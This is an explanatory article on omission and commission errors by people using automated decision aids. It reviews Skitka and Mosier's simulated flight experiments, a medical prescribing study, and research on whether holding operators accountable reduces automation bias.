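# Errors of omission when automated decision aids miss events

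## What an omission error is and how it differs from a commission error

An automated decision aid monitors for events and prompts a person, who remains responsible for acting. Examples include cockpit warning systems, software that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray, and software that sorts the alarms from the fence around a nuclear site. Engineers usually introduce these aids to reduce human error, and the aids often do. But they are imperfect, and a person who has got used to one can miss events that the aid misses (an omission error) or follow the aid when it is wrong (a commission error).

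A driver makes an omission error when a parking sensor fails to detect a thin post and the driver, relying on the sensor to beep, reverses into it even though it is in plain view in the mirror. The same driver makes a commission error by following a satellite navigation route into a street with a no-entry sign at the corner. In both cases, the driver had better information than the aid provided and did not use it.

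Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies of omission and commission errors, defines them roughly as follows. People make omission errors when they fail to notice a problem because an automated aid fails to detect it. They make commission errors when they follow an automated directive or warning without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it.

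An aid miss is a real event that the aid fails to flag. An omission error is a person's failure to respond to an aid miss, although other available information showed the event. This definition leaves out whether the aid caused the failure, which makes errors easier to count. Drivers without parking sensors also hit posts, so nobody can tell from one dented bumper whether a silent sensor was to blame. The omission rate is the share of aid misses that the person also misses. Measuring how much of that rate comes from having the aid requires a comparison group that faces the same events without it. Commission errors allow no such comparison, as Skitka noted, because people without the aid receive no wrong prompts to follow.

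In her simulated flying task, Skitka scored an omission error only when a participant did nothing about an unflagged event. A participant who pressed the wrong button had still noticed the event, so that was a different kind of mistake.

### When a miss counts as an omission error

Most of the weight in this definition falls on "other available information".

Skitka's participants had four gauges on their screen and a monitoring aid that usually announced when a needle went into the red. She told them that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. If a needle went into the red, the aid stayed silent, and the participant did nothing, that was a clear case of an omission error, because the correct information was on the same screen and the participant had good reason to trust it.

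An alarm station operator receives a site's security alarms, judges them and directs the response. The operator has cameras along the whole fence but sees a camera's picture only after selecting it. If somebody climbs the fence and software classifies the sensor's signal as an animal, no alarm appears, although the operator could have seen the climber by selecting the right camera.

This should count as an omission error too. The aid's silence removed the operator's reason to look, and excluding everyone who had not looked would leave out much of the behaviour the term is meant to describe. Still, this case is less clear-cut than the one with the gauges. An operator who has a duty to check four cameras every few minutes and doesn't has plainly left something undone. But if there are two hundred cameras and no such duty, the picture was available only in a loose sense, and much of the blame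 shifts to whoever laid out the station. The omission rate in this sort of task therefore depends partly on how much work the search takes, so two experiments can produce different rates from equally attentive people.

Suppose instead that the climber picks a stretch of fence where the camera is dead. This is a system failure, not an omission error, because nothing in the room shows the event and even a perfect operator would miss it. The distinction matters both for fairness to the operator and for choosing a remedy. Training, accountability or a second person watching might conceivably reduce omission errors, but they can't help with an event that left no trace on any screen, which requires another sensor or a better aid. Designers can also unintentionally turn a possible omission error into a system failure. If software hides an alarm but keeps the video, the operator still has a chance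 of catching the software's mistake, but that chance is lost if the software discards the video too.

### Alerts, silence and two kinds of trust

At any moment, an event is either occurring or not, and the aid either raises an alert or stays silent, which gives four combinations. The invented numbers below are for an aid that monitors 10,000 one-minute intervals (about a week), ten of which contain a real event.

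| | The aid raises an alert | The aid stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Event** | 8 intervals. Correct alert: acting is right. | 2 intervals. Aid miss: doing nothing is an omission error if other information shows the event. |
| **No event** | 90 intervals. False alarm: acting without checking, or against contrary information, is a commission error. | 9,900 intervals. Correct silence: doing nothing is right. |

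In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting when the aid raises an alert, from reliance, which is taking the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong. Compliance therefore belongs in the left-hand column of the table and reliance in the right-hand column. Neither is an error in itself, since a person who did neither would have no use for the aid.

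Anyone who learns from experience in this example will come to doubt the alerts and trust the silence. Of 98 alerts, 8 are real, so compliance is correct about one time in twelve. Of 9,902 silent intervals, 2 contain an event, so reliance is wrong about once in 5,000. Yet those 2 missed events are a fifth of all the real events. When events are rare, an aid can miss many of them and its silence will still be right nearly every time, which helps to explain why a sensible person might stop checking.

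The table simplifies in two ways. First, many aids recommend an action as well as announcing an event, and the recommendation can be wrong when the event is real. A pilot who shuts down the left engine on an automated recommendation, when the instruments show that the fire is in the right one, has made a commission error even though there was a fire. Second, a person can fail in the top left-hand cell by ignoring one of the eight real alerts after ninety false ones. The event goes unanswered, but this is a failure of compliance rather than an omission error, because the aid did flag the event.

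### Automation bias and complacency

The term "automation bias" comes from Skitka's work in the 1990s with Kathleen Mosier, then at NASA's Ames Research Center. The aviation industry had automated its cockpits largely because so many accidents were traced to human error. Skitka was concerned that the new equipment might introduce new errors while removing the old ones. She and Mosier used "automation bias" to mean relying on an aid's output instead of searching for information oneself. This can lead to an omission error, in which a person misses an event because the aid is silent and they don't check the instruments, or a commission error, in which they act on a wrong alert without checking.

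Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its failures warrant. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but they differ in at least two ways.

An operator can be complacent without making any error, for example by never looking at the cameras during a week in which the aid misses nothing. To detect complacency, a researcher therefore has to observe or infer the operator's checking, and needs a standard for how much checking is enough. Someone who looks at a gauge once an hour is not complacent if the aid fails once in ten years and the failure does little harm. So an omission error does not prove complacency, because a person can check at a reasonable rate and still be looking elsewhere when the rare failure comes.

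Commission errors may have more than one cause. Some people follow a wrong prompt without looking at the instruments, which complacency, or too little checking, could explain. Others may look, see that the instruments disagree with the aid, and follow the aid anyway, which complacency does not explain. Skitka tried to separate these two explanations with scenario studies that made the automated and other information equally prominent, so that nobody had to search for either.

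According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments on complacency and automation bias, researchers had typically treated the two as independent problems. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Automation bias leads to omission and commission errors when decision aids are imperfect. The review concludes that the two overlap and that attention plays a central role in both. Omission errors seem to fall squarely in the overlap, since the driver who hits the post can be described either as substituting the beep for the mirror or as checking the mirror too seldom.

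Research on omission errors is older and narrower than the current debate about AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists risks to human autonomy among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI, and describes the evidence on AI risks in general as slow to emerge and difficult to assess. Experiments on omission errors mostly use simple, purpose-built aids, and the experimenter often plans the aid's failures in advance. This makes the errors much easier to measure but the experiments somewhat less realistic.

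### Two meanings of "false alarm"

In the experiments, a false alarm is any alert that doesn't correspond to an event, whatever caused the alert. People who run nuclear security systems use the term more narrowly, so readers who assume it means the same thing in both literatures will misread some numbers.

A glossary from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear sites in the US, defines a false alarm as one with no apparent cause. A malfunction or electromagnetic interference may have caused it, but the operator cannot tell what did. A nuisance alarm has a known and harmless cause, such as a deer or a gust of wind. The commission's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023), a draft revision of its guide to fence sensors, lists three types of alarm: false, nuisance and actual. Security staff assess which type an alarm is, usually by watching video from just before,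 during and after the sensor went off.

A psychologist would count an alarm caused by a deer at the fence as a false alarm, but a site's log would record it as a nuisance alarm. The psychologist's category includes both the false alarms and the nuisance alarms that a regulator counts separately. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (1997) sets a design goal of at most one false alarm and one nuisance alarm per zone per day, with zones typically no longer than 100 metres. A two-kilometre fence needs at least twenty zones of that length. With twenty, the site could meet the goal and still have forty alarms a day without an intruder, all of which a psychologist would call false.

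Some evidence suggests that the regulator's distinction matters to the people who receive the alarms. Lees and Lee's *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* drew a similar distinction for collision warnings in cars, separating false alarms, which occur at random and make no sense to the driver, from unnecessary alarms, which the system raises in situations the driver can recognise but does not consider hazardous. In a driving simulator, the two had different effects on trust and compliance. Drivers apparently experience an alarm they can explain differently from one they can't, even when neither signals a real hazard.

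### How the errors add up

The omission rate covers only the events that the aid misses. Somebody who has to decide whether to install an aid will want to know how many events go unanswered altogether. Let m be the share of events that the aid misses, o the omission rate, and r the share of flagged events that the person still fails to act on. Then:

total miss rate = m × o + (1 − m) × r

The left-hand term counts events that both the aid and the person missed, and the right-hand term counts those that the aid caught but the person did not act on.

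Suppose a person working alone misses 10% of events, then starts using an aid that misses 5% of them (m = 0.05). The person now relies on the aid, and misses 40% of the events it does not flag (o = 0.40) and 2% of those it does (r = 0.02). Out of 1,000 events, the aid fails to flag 50, and the person misses 20 of those. The aid flags the other 950, and the person fails to act on 19 of them. The total miss rate falls from 10% to 3.9% (39 events), but the person is now four times as likely to miss an event that the aid does not flag.

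These numbers are invented, but Skitka found the same pattern in her flight task. Participants with the aid missed more of the unflagged events than participants without it, but still performed better over the whole session. A high omission rate therefore doesn't prove that an aid does harm, and people may have stopped watching even when their overall score is good.

If b is the miss rate of the person alone and o is larger than r, the aid lowers the total miss rate when m is below (b − r) / (o − r) and raises it when m is above that. In the example, the threshold is 0.08 / 0.38, or about 21%. This calculation treats o and r as fixed, which is doubtful, since people who repeatedly notice an aid's mistakes may well start to check it more.

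The formula also holds only if every event the aid misses is visible somewhere else. Skitka designed her task so that this was true. At a real site, some share u of the aid's misses will be system failures, which the person cannot catch, so the left-hand term becomes m × (u + (1 − u) × o).

A more serious problem is that m is an average over all events, and the events that matter most may not be average. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells the sites it licenses to presume that adversaries are determined and knowledgeable. An intruder who knows which approaches the software mistakes for animals will use one of them. For that intruder, m is close to 1, the right-hand term is close to zero, and the total miss rate is about the omission rate, which is 40% in the example, compared with 10% for an operator who never had the aid.

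## The same events with and without an aid: the simulated flight experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, of NASA's Ames Research Center, compared people with and without an aid on the same events, using 80 undergraduates and a simple flight simulator. Skitka described the experiment in her report to NASA, and the three published it as a journal paper in 1999.

### The task

Each participant worked alone with a joystick, a box of buttons and a screen split into four quarters. A target circle drifted around the top right quarter, and the participant used the joystick to keep it lined up with a symbol for their own aircraft. This task never stopped and needed the most constant attention. A pink square moved across a map in the bottom right quarter, and whenever it reached a red or blue triangle (a waypoint), the participant pressed the matching button, as if radioing a position to a control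 tower.

The gauges were in the bottom left. If one needle went into the red, the participant had to press that gauge's button. If three went into the red together, the participant had to press a reset button instead. If the participant didn't respond within ten seconds, the needle returned to normal by itself and the event was missed.

Half of the participants also had an aid in the top left that announced events and told them what to do.

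After two practice runs, each participant completed eight trials of 8 minutes and 20 seconds. The trials contained 100 events in total: 22 waypoints, 22 three-gauge events and 56 single-gauge events. An event occurred every 40 seconds on average, far more often than in most monitoring jobs.

The aid announced 88 of the events correctly and missed six, two of each kind of event. For the remaining six it gave a wrong directive, which the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had warned the aided participants about both kinds of failure. They had also said that the map, like the gauges, was always right.

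### What the aid changed

Aided participants missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while unaided participants missed an average of 0.18 of the same six (3%). Yet the aided group scored higher over the whole session.

| Events | Average score with the aid | Average score without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
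| 6 for which the aid gave a wrong directive | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Skitka did not report the "about 6" separately, but it is what remains after subtracting the unaided group's other scores from its total.

The aided group made more errors when the aid gave a wrong directive than when it failed to report an event. On average, participants followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65%. Only one participant resisted all six, and nearly a quarter followed every one.

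Skitka remarked that people performed almost exactly at the level of the aid, which was right for 88 events out of 100. They did not reach this level by obeying the aid blindly. Somebody who did that would get all 88 announced events right and the other twelve wrong. The participants got about five of the announced events wrong, but they got between five and six of the other twelve right.

The participants don't seem to have gained anything by missing events. The two groups did not differ significantly in tracking with the joystick, though people who had stopped watching the gauges might have been expected to do better at it. The groups also found the task equally difficult and reported equal effort.

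Skitka concluded that the omission errors did not come from a general tendency towards complacency, meaning a carelessness that people would show with or without an aid. The unaided group's 3% miss rate is good evidence for that conclusion. The aided group may still have been complacent in another sense, by checking the automated system too seldom. The messages in the top left may also have drawn people's eyes away from the gauges, but Skitka did not record where anyone looked. The comparison therefore shows that having the aid led to the misses, but it does not show how.

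### Two figures that don't fit

Skitka wrote in both the discussion and the abstract that aided participants were 65% accurate on the six unannounced events. But they missed an average of 2.44 of the six, which leaves 3.56 responses, or 59%.

The total score shows that 3.56 is right and 65% is wrong. Adding 83.03, 3.56 and 2.08 gives 88.67, the total that Skitka reported, whereas an accuracy of 65% would have made it about 89.0. The 65% probably came from the commission errors, since 3.92 out of six is 65%. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), an account of the 1999 paper, supports this by giving the aided group's error rate as 41% when the aid was silent and 65% when the aid was wrong.

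The statistical test of the omission errors has a similar problem. Skitka reported it with 62 degrees of freedom, which for two groups means 64 participants, whereas her other tests imply 79. It would be worrying if 15 people had dropped out of the most important comparison, but the 62 is almost certainly a misprint. The test statistic, F, depends on the difference between the groups, the spread within them and the number of participants, so readers can recalculate it from her averages and spread. With 79 participants, F is about 44.2, close to the 44.32 she reported. With 64, it is at most 36.

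The same spread shows that the aided participants differed widely from one another. Their standard deviation must have been about two events, roughly what one would see if every score from zero to six misses were equally common. Some people caught nearly everything and others almost nothing, so the omission rate of 41% does not describe a typical participant.

### Noticing an event and pressing the right button

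The miss-rate formula has no place for wrong directives, so leave those six events out. The aid then missed 6 of 94 events (m = 0.064). Participants missed 41% of those (o = 0.41) and got 5.6% of the announced events wrong (r = 0.056):

total miss rate = 0.064 × 0.41 + 0.936 × 0.056 = 0.079

Aided participants therefore failed on 7.9% of the events, and unaided participants on 17.4%. On these figures, the aid would have to miss about a third of all events before people did better without it.

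This is probably too generous to the aid, because Skitka counted any response to the six unannounced events, even the wrong button, but only the correct response to the 88 ordinary events. Unaided participants failed to respond to 3% of the six but got 18% of the 88 wrong, although both sets contained the same three kinds of event (in somewhat different proportions) and nobody announced either set to them. Most likely, they noticed nearly everything and often pressed the wrong button.

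Because the aid told people which button to press, much of its benefit may have come from helping them choose the response, and it may have done little to help them notice events.

If unaided participants overlooked 3% of all 94 events, they overlooked about 2.8. Aided participants overlooked 2.44 unannounced events, plus an unknown share of the 4.97 announced events that they got wrong, so their total was between 2.4 and 7.4. Compared with the unaided figure, the aid at best hardly changed the number of events people overlooked and at worst more than doubled it. Even in the best case, the aid would stop helping people notice events if it missed more than about 7% of them, and it already missed 6.4%.

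This estimate is rough, since the 3% comes from only about seven misses in 240 chances. Still, the aided group's better total offers little reassurance to someone choosing an aid for a job where responding to events is simple but noticing them is hard.

### Relying on an aid that people doubted

After the session, aided participants estimated that the aid had announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its directives had been correct. Skitka put the true figure at 94% for both. Participants had underestimated the aid they relied on, which counts against the simplest explanation of omission errors, that people overestimate their aids.

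This is less strange than it sounds, because the aid was rarely silent when there was an event. The eight trials contained 400 ten-second intervals. If each event filled one interval, the aid was silent for 306 of them, and only six of those (2%) contained an event. Somebody who thought that the aid missed 19% of events would still expect its silence to be right about 94% of the time. But checking a gauge took only a glance, so this can't be the whole explanation.

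Skitka also asked participants whether the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the waypoints. Those who agreed more strongly made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one) and more commission errors (0.66). Those who believed the aid made them more accurate also made more errors of both kinds.

These correlations fit one of the explanations Aviation Today attributed to Skitka and her colleagues, which is that people treat the aid as a member of the team and leave part of the job to it. But a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in omission errors. Participants also answered the questions afterwards, so those who had spent an hour waiting for the aid's announcements may just have been describing what they did.

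Skitka's description of how trust in the aid related to errors does not match her table of correlations. She wrote that the participants who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and she found this contradictory. In the table, participants who estimated that the aid had missed more events made fewer omission errors (a correlation of −0.32, not marked as statistically significant), and those who estimated that it had given more wrong directives made fewer commission errors (−0.44, marked as significant). Participants who thought the aid less reliable therefore tended to make fewer errors. Her sentence appears to have the relationship backwards, and reversing it removes the contradiction.

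This doesn't show that distrust protects people, because participants who caught more of the aid's failures would also have remembered more of them when Skitka asked.

### Why people follow wrong directives

An omission error in this task almost has to involve not looking at the gauge, or looking without taking in what it showed. A commission error could also come from believing the aid over the gauges. Skitka tested this possibility with three written scenarios, given to 200 students in all.

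In one scenario, students imagined smelling smoke while flying an aircraft. The computer indicated that the first engine was on fire, but the gauges showed that the second engine was failing. Skitka told the students how reliable each source was and asked which engine they would shut down, then repeated the question with different reliabilities and risks. She scored each choice as +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. The average score was 0.01, compared with −0.01 in a scenario about a car and 0.04 in one about a nuclear reactor. Students who saw both sources therefore had no general preference for the computer.

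The reactor scenario also included something close to an omission error. Half of the students read that the gauges showed the reactor overheating while the computer detected no problem. These students leaned towards shutting it down, with an average of −0.38. Some of this was a preference for acting over doing nothing, since students leaned just as far towards a shutdown when only the computer recommended one. But the lack of a computer warning did not reassure most people who already knew what the gauges showed, which supports the view that omission errors come mainly from not checking other information.

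Skitka concluded that the same is true of commission errors, but the evidence for this is weaker. A student who reads that the gauges are right 90% of the time and the computer 50% of the time has an easier problem than a pilot who must find the gauge, read it and remember how far to trust it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which some people followed wrong advice even after viewing all the information they needed to reject it. In Skitka's next experiment, teaching people about both kinds of error reduced only the commission errors, which is hard to explain if both have the same cause.

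### A similar experiment with medical students

Many experiments on automation bias don't test what people overlook when an aid gives no alert. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a comparison of the United States Military Academy with the general public, measured only commission errors because participants could not correct an answer without first receiving the experimental treatment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes its evidence about overlooked problems from aviation and monitoring tasks with older, non-AI systems. Its most detailed example with AI, an experiment with 2,784 people, is about people failing to correct wrong suggestions, especially when doing so took extra effort.

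Lyell and colleagues did make the comparison needed to measure omission errors. They asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe drugs for nine invented patients, using simulated prescribing software. One drug on each patient's list was unsafe for that patient. For three patients, the software warned about the unsafe drug. For another three, it missed the unsafe drug and warned about a safe one instead, and for the last three it did no checking. The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference, which served the same purpose as Skitka's gauges.

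The students missed 49% of the unsafe drugs when the software did no checking, 8% when it warned them correctly and 78% when it should have warned them but didn't. Interruptions and longer drug lists made no significant difference.

An aid that missed the problem raised the medical students' miss rate by 29 percentage points, compared with 38 in the flight task. The relative increases differ much more. The miss rate became about 14 times as high in the flight task but only 1.6 times as high among the medical students, largely because they missed half of the unsafe drugs even without the software. An unsafe drug is harder to spot than a needle in a red zone, because recognising it takes medical knowledge or a search through the reference.

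Lyell and colleagues also found a way to compare commission errors, which Skitka had considered impossible. The false alerts advised students not to prescribe a safe drug, and a student can leave out a safe drug without any alert. Students left out the safe drug for 64% of patients when they received a false alert and for 7% when the software did no checking.

The 78% is probably somewhat too high as a measure of the effect of silence alone. Whenever the software missed the unsafe drug, it also raised a false alert for the same patient. A student who removed the safe drug may have thought they had found the problem and stopped looking. This can't have happened in the same way in Skitka's experiment, where the silences and the wrong directives belonged to different events.

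Even with the 78%, the miss-rate formula favours the software, which would reduce the number of unsafe drugs students prescribe as long as it missed fewer than about 59% of them. The formula leaves out the harm to patients who go without a safe drug because of a false alert.

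## Holding people accountable: students, airline pilots and later tests

In the flight task, participants who said the aid let them off-load responsibility also missed more of the unannounced events. If people stop checking because they see it as the aid's job, telling them they will have to answer for what they miss might help. Researchers have tried this with students and airline pilots, and it seems to have worked only with the students.

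Accountability here means expecting to explain one's actions to somebody. Wilkins's (2019) master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, distinguishes it from responsibility, which means having a duty. An operator whose job includes watching the cameras is responsible for watching them, and is also accountable if a supervisor will ask which cameras they looked at and why.

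### Students who had to answer for their accuracy

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the main experiment in 2000, again using simulated flight. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, who later ran their own experiment on hiring software, report in *Check the box!* (2023) that making people answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. Wilkins says this accountability reduced both omission and commission errors.

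This is the most direct evidence that accountability can lower the omission rate. The experimenters decided who would be held accountable, so the result can't be explained simply by careful people feeling more accountable than careless ones.

However, the experimental conditions favoured accountability. Wilkins notes that in earlier experiments the researcher was present as an authority figure, and people tend to do what such a figure wants. Participants in a short experiment also know that any questions will come soon, whereas an operator on a night shift may expect them only after an incident, and most shifts have none. Wilkins adds that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, because most of the experiments seem to have been short.

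He also cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability generally helps most when people learn of it before they decide and don't know who they will answer to. An employer can easily meet the first condition but not the second, since most employees know their supervisor and have a fair idea of what the supervisor wants to hear.

### Why it matters what people answer for

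Accountability gives people a reason to work at whatever they will have to explain, which may not include catching the events that the aid misses. A participant in the flight task who was accountable only for tracking the target would have had good reason to look at the gauges less. One who was accountable for speed might have waited for the aid's announcements and obeyed them at once. Accountability for overall performance or decision accuracy may have helped because both depend on catching events, including those that the aid doesn't announce.

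Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell events from background noise, makes the point more precise. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the standard formula for the best threshold for acting, β:

β = [(1 − p) / p] × [(value of correctly doing nothing − value of acting wrongly) / (value of catching an event − value of missing one)]

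Here p is the probability of an event. A person should act when the evidence they see is at least β times as likely with an event as without one.

In the earlier invented example of 10,000 one-minute intervals, ten of which contain an event, p is 1 in 1,000 without an aid and (1 − p) / p is 999. When the aid is silent, p falls to 2 in 9,902 and (1 − p) / p rises to 4,950. A person who uses the aid sensibly should therefore demand about five times as much evidence before acting during a silence. Checking the cameras also becomes less worthwhile, because a glance during a silence is only about a fifth as likely to coincide with an event.

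Accountability doesn't change how often the aid misses events, but it can change the values in the formula. If a missed event leads to an unpleasant interview, the difference in value between catching an event and missing one grows, and β falls. In this example, that difference would have to become about five times as large to cancel out the effect of the aid's silence. Holding people accountable for acting unnecessarily has the opposite effect. An operator whose supervisor complains about every unnecessary patrol has a reason to act less readily, and perhaps to look less often.

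Some evidence from outside automation also suggests that it matters what people are held accountable for. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* reports a ten-month tournament in which the organisers randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their results, for how they reasoned, for both or for neither. Accountable forecasters were more accurate than the others. Those who answered for results were more accurate than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time.

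This is hard to apply to jobs in which real events are rare. A forecaster's predictions eventually turn out right or wrong, but an operator may work for years without a real intruder, so a supervisor has few results to judge. The supervisor could instead judge operators on how often they check the cameras, but that resembles the kind of accountability that improved forecasts less. Staged intrusions would provide some results, but only if operators couldn't tell when a test was coming.

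Accountability can also make judgement worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, found that it strengthened the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information leads people to give too little weight to useful information. In the flight task, using more information could only help, because the gauges and the map were always right. In a room full of screens that mostly show nothing of interest, an accountable person might check more screens but judge the information on them less well.

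### Airline pilots

While the student research was under way, Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues tested how accountability affected commercial pilots of aircraft with highly automated cockpits. The pilots flew simulated flights in which they could make omission and commission errors. The accountability the experimenters imposed had no significant effect on the pilots' performance.

The researchers then compared the pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Those who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors.

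*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), an early summary of the research, emphasised this more encouraging result. It reported that in one experiment with students and one with pilots, participants who *perceived themselves* as accountable checked more and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) used similar wording. A reader could easily take this to mean that making pilots accountable had worked.

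The result for perceived accountability is a correlation that the researchers found after the fact. Although they could choose which pilots to hold accountable, they couldn't control how accountable each pilot felt. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check their instruments more, without either causing the other.

A hypothetical example shows how large a gap this could produce. Suppose that 20 careful pilots miss 20% of the events the aid misses, and 20 less careful pilots miss 60%. Fifteen of the careful pilots say they feel accountable, but only five of the less careful pilots do. The pilots who feel accountable then miss 30% of these events on average, compared with 50% for the rest, even though feeling accountable has no effect on how anyone checks.

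The pilots' behavior during the session could also have influenced how responsible they said they felt. A pilot who happened to catch a failure early might have started checking more, and afterwards described that as taking responsibility. This explanation works only if the pilots answered the question after flying.

The result could also be due to chance, because researchers whose main comparison fails can search their data for many other relationships. If none of ten unrelated questionnaire answers matters, testing each at the usual 5% level still gives about a 40% chance of at least one "significant" result. The similar correlation among the students makes chance less likely, but it doesn't help rule out conscientiousness, since students vary in that too.

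The lack of a significant effect also does not prove that the imposed accountability did nothing. If pilots missed about as many events as the aided students in the earlier flight task, and varied as much, an 80% chance of detecting a halving of omission errors would require about 45 pilots in each group, which is a lot to recruit for a simulator study.

If the imposed accountability really had little effect on pilots, the most likely reason is that they already feel accountable. They answer to their airline for every flight, so an experimenter's instructions add little, whereas students who take part for course credit start with almost nothing at stake.

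*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers some support for this explanation. It counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not (though its breakdown of the nine adds up to ten). Those four all gave experts tasks that fitted their work, and three other studies that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker bias. Several of the studies that did find bias used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. But experts also know more than online workers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of incentive from that of knowledge. The evidence also mostly concerns people who accept wrong recommendations, which is closer to commission than to omission.

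Even if pilots already feel accountable, they still make both omission and commission errors. Mosier and colleagues noted that pilots make them in simulated flight and describe them in their own reports.

### Remembering cues that were not there

When the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected but that were absent. For example, a pilot who shut down an engine because of a false fire warning might recall a high temperature reading that never appeared.

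This is a problem for any accountability that relies on interviews. The pilot may sincerely describe, in detail, checks that would have justified the decision. An investigator who believes the account will conclude that the instruments failed, or that the pilot checked and was unlucky, when the pilot may not have checked at all.

The example is about a commission error, where people falsely remember a reason for having acted. People who make omission errors might also falsely remember looking at a gauge they ignored, although the finding doesn't establish that. Either way, a record of which displays somebody opened, and when, would be better evidence than their memory. Researchers studying radiologists have also varied whether the AI's results stay on file.

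### Students identifying enemies with a poor aid

Wilkins found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation, the 2000 flight experiment and an experiment by Shah and Bliss. Both had positive results. He did not include the pilot experiment, in which imposed accountability had no significant effect, so his account is probably too favourable.

Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 undergraduates identify targets in a simulated combat task with the help of an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. The experimenters held only some of the students accountable. Students with the 60% aid made more identification errors than those with the 80% aid, but this difference disappeared among students held accountable.

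The result fits the idea that accountable people check more, since checking matters most when the aid is poor, but it is fairly weak evidence. If the experimenters divided the students evenly, each combination of reliability and accountability had only 13 people. With groups this small, a difference can easily reach significance in one pair and not in another by chance.

It also provides little evidence about omission. An identification error could mean firing on a friendly soldier because the aid labelled him an enemy, or failing to recognise an enemy whom the aid had missed. The main result combines the two, and Shah and Bliss focused largely on people who comply too readily with a faulty aid. An aid that is wrong 40% of the time also gives its users constant reminders to check, so accountability may have less effect when an aid fails once a month.

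### An interview with no authority figure in the room

Wilkins tested whether accountability would still work without a researcher in the room. He had 40 people play a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. He told half of them that he would interview them afterwards and the other half that he was not collecting data.

Three of the eleven measures differed significantly between the groups: the number of resources shared, the player's score and the automated partner's score. The title of the published version, *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021), gives the direction of the main effect.

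The game had no unannounced events to miss, so the experiment doesn't measure omission errors. Its comparison group was also unusual, because those participants believed that nobody was collecting data and so had less reason to try than people who just weren't expecting an interview.

Wilkins measured accountability by asking players how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, and the groups did not differ significantly. So the promise of an interview changed what players did without clearly changing how accountable they said they felt. Among the pilots, imposed accountability had no clear effect on behaviour, but those who felt more accountable tended to check better. Either the questions in these experiments measure the feeling poorly, or accountability works mainly through something else.

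### Telling people that they are responsible

Kupfer and colleagues tested reminding people that the decision is theirs, a weaker measure that is probably more common in workplaces. Participants chose job applicants using a dashboard that recommended candidates. Some received only general information about the system, some also learned that it could make errors, and some learned that they were responsible for the decision.

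Participants who knew the recommendations might contain errors checked them more thoroughly. Those who had been reminded of their responsibility did not, which the researchers had not expected. Checking seemed worthwhile because people who checked more tended to choose more suitable applicants, though this too is only a correlation.

The signal detection formula suggests why the two messages might differ. Learning that a system makes errors leads people to think a check is more likely to find something. A reminder of responsibility can work only by making a mistake seem more serious, and mistakes in a laboratory have almost no consequences, regardless of the instructions. Wilkins's distinction also matters here, because these participants learned that they had a duty, not that somebody would question them about it.

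The experiment was about accepting recommendations, so it applies mainly to commission errors. Hiring software can produce something like an omission error when it ranks a good applicant low and nobody opens the file, but the researchers did not set out to measure an omission rate. Information about an aid's errors may also be less effective at preventing omission errors. The aided participants in Skitka's flight task knew that the aid could miss events but still made many omission errors.

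The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. That is a fair description, but an employer is unlikely to reduce the bias much by adding a line about responsibility to the operating manual.

### Responsibility for a system that outperforms its user

People may also ignore such reminders because they can tell how little they contribute. Douer and Meyer proposed a way to measure that contribution:

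responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is the person's action and Y is the aid's output. H(X), the entropy of the person's actions, measures how uncertain an observer would be about what the person will do. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows what the aid indicated. Somebody who always does what the aid indicates scores 0, and somebody whose actions are unrelated to the aid's output scores 1.

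In two laboratory experiments, people classified items with help from systems of varying ability. The model's predictions correlated strongly with both the responsibility people took and the responsibility they felt. The main exception was that people who were poor at the task relied too little on a much better system, and so took on more responsibility than was best. Douer and Meyer concluded that when a system far outperforms its user, the user's share of responsibility will be small even if the user formally has a major role.

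If that is right, telling people that they are fully responsible contradicts what they experience all day. But the measure is not very sensitive to omission errors. In the 10,000-minute example, an operator who acts on all ten real events and nothing else scores 0.59. An operator who judges every alert correctly but never checks for events when the aid is silent acts on eight and scores 0.43. The second operator makes every possible omission error but still gets nearly three quarters of the perfect score, because most of the measured contribution comes from sorting real alerts from false ones.

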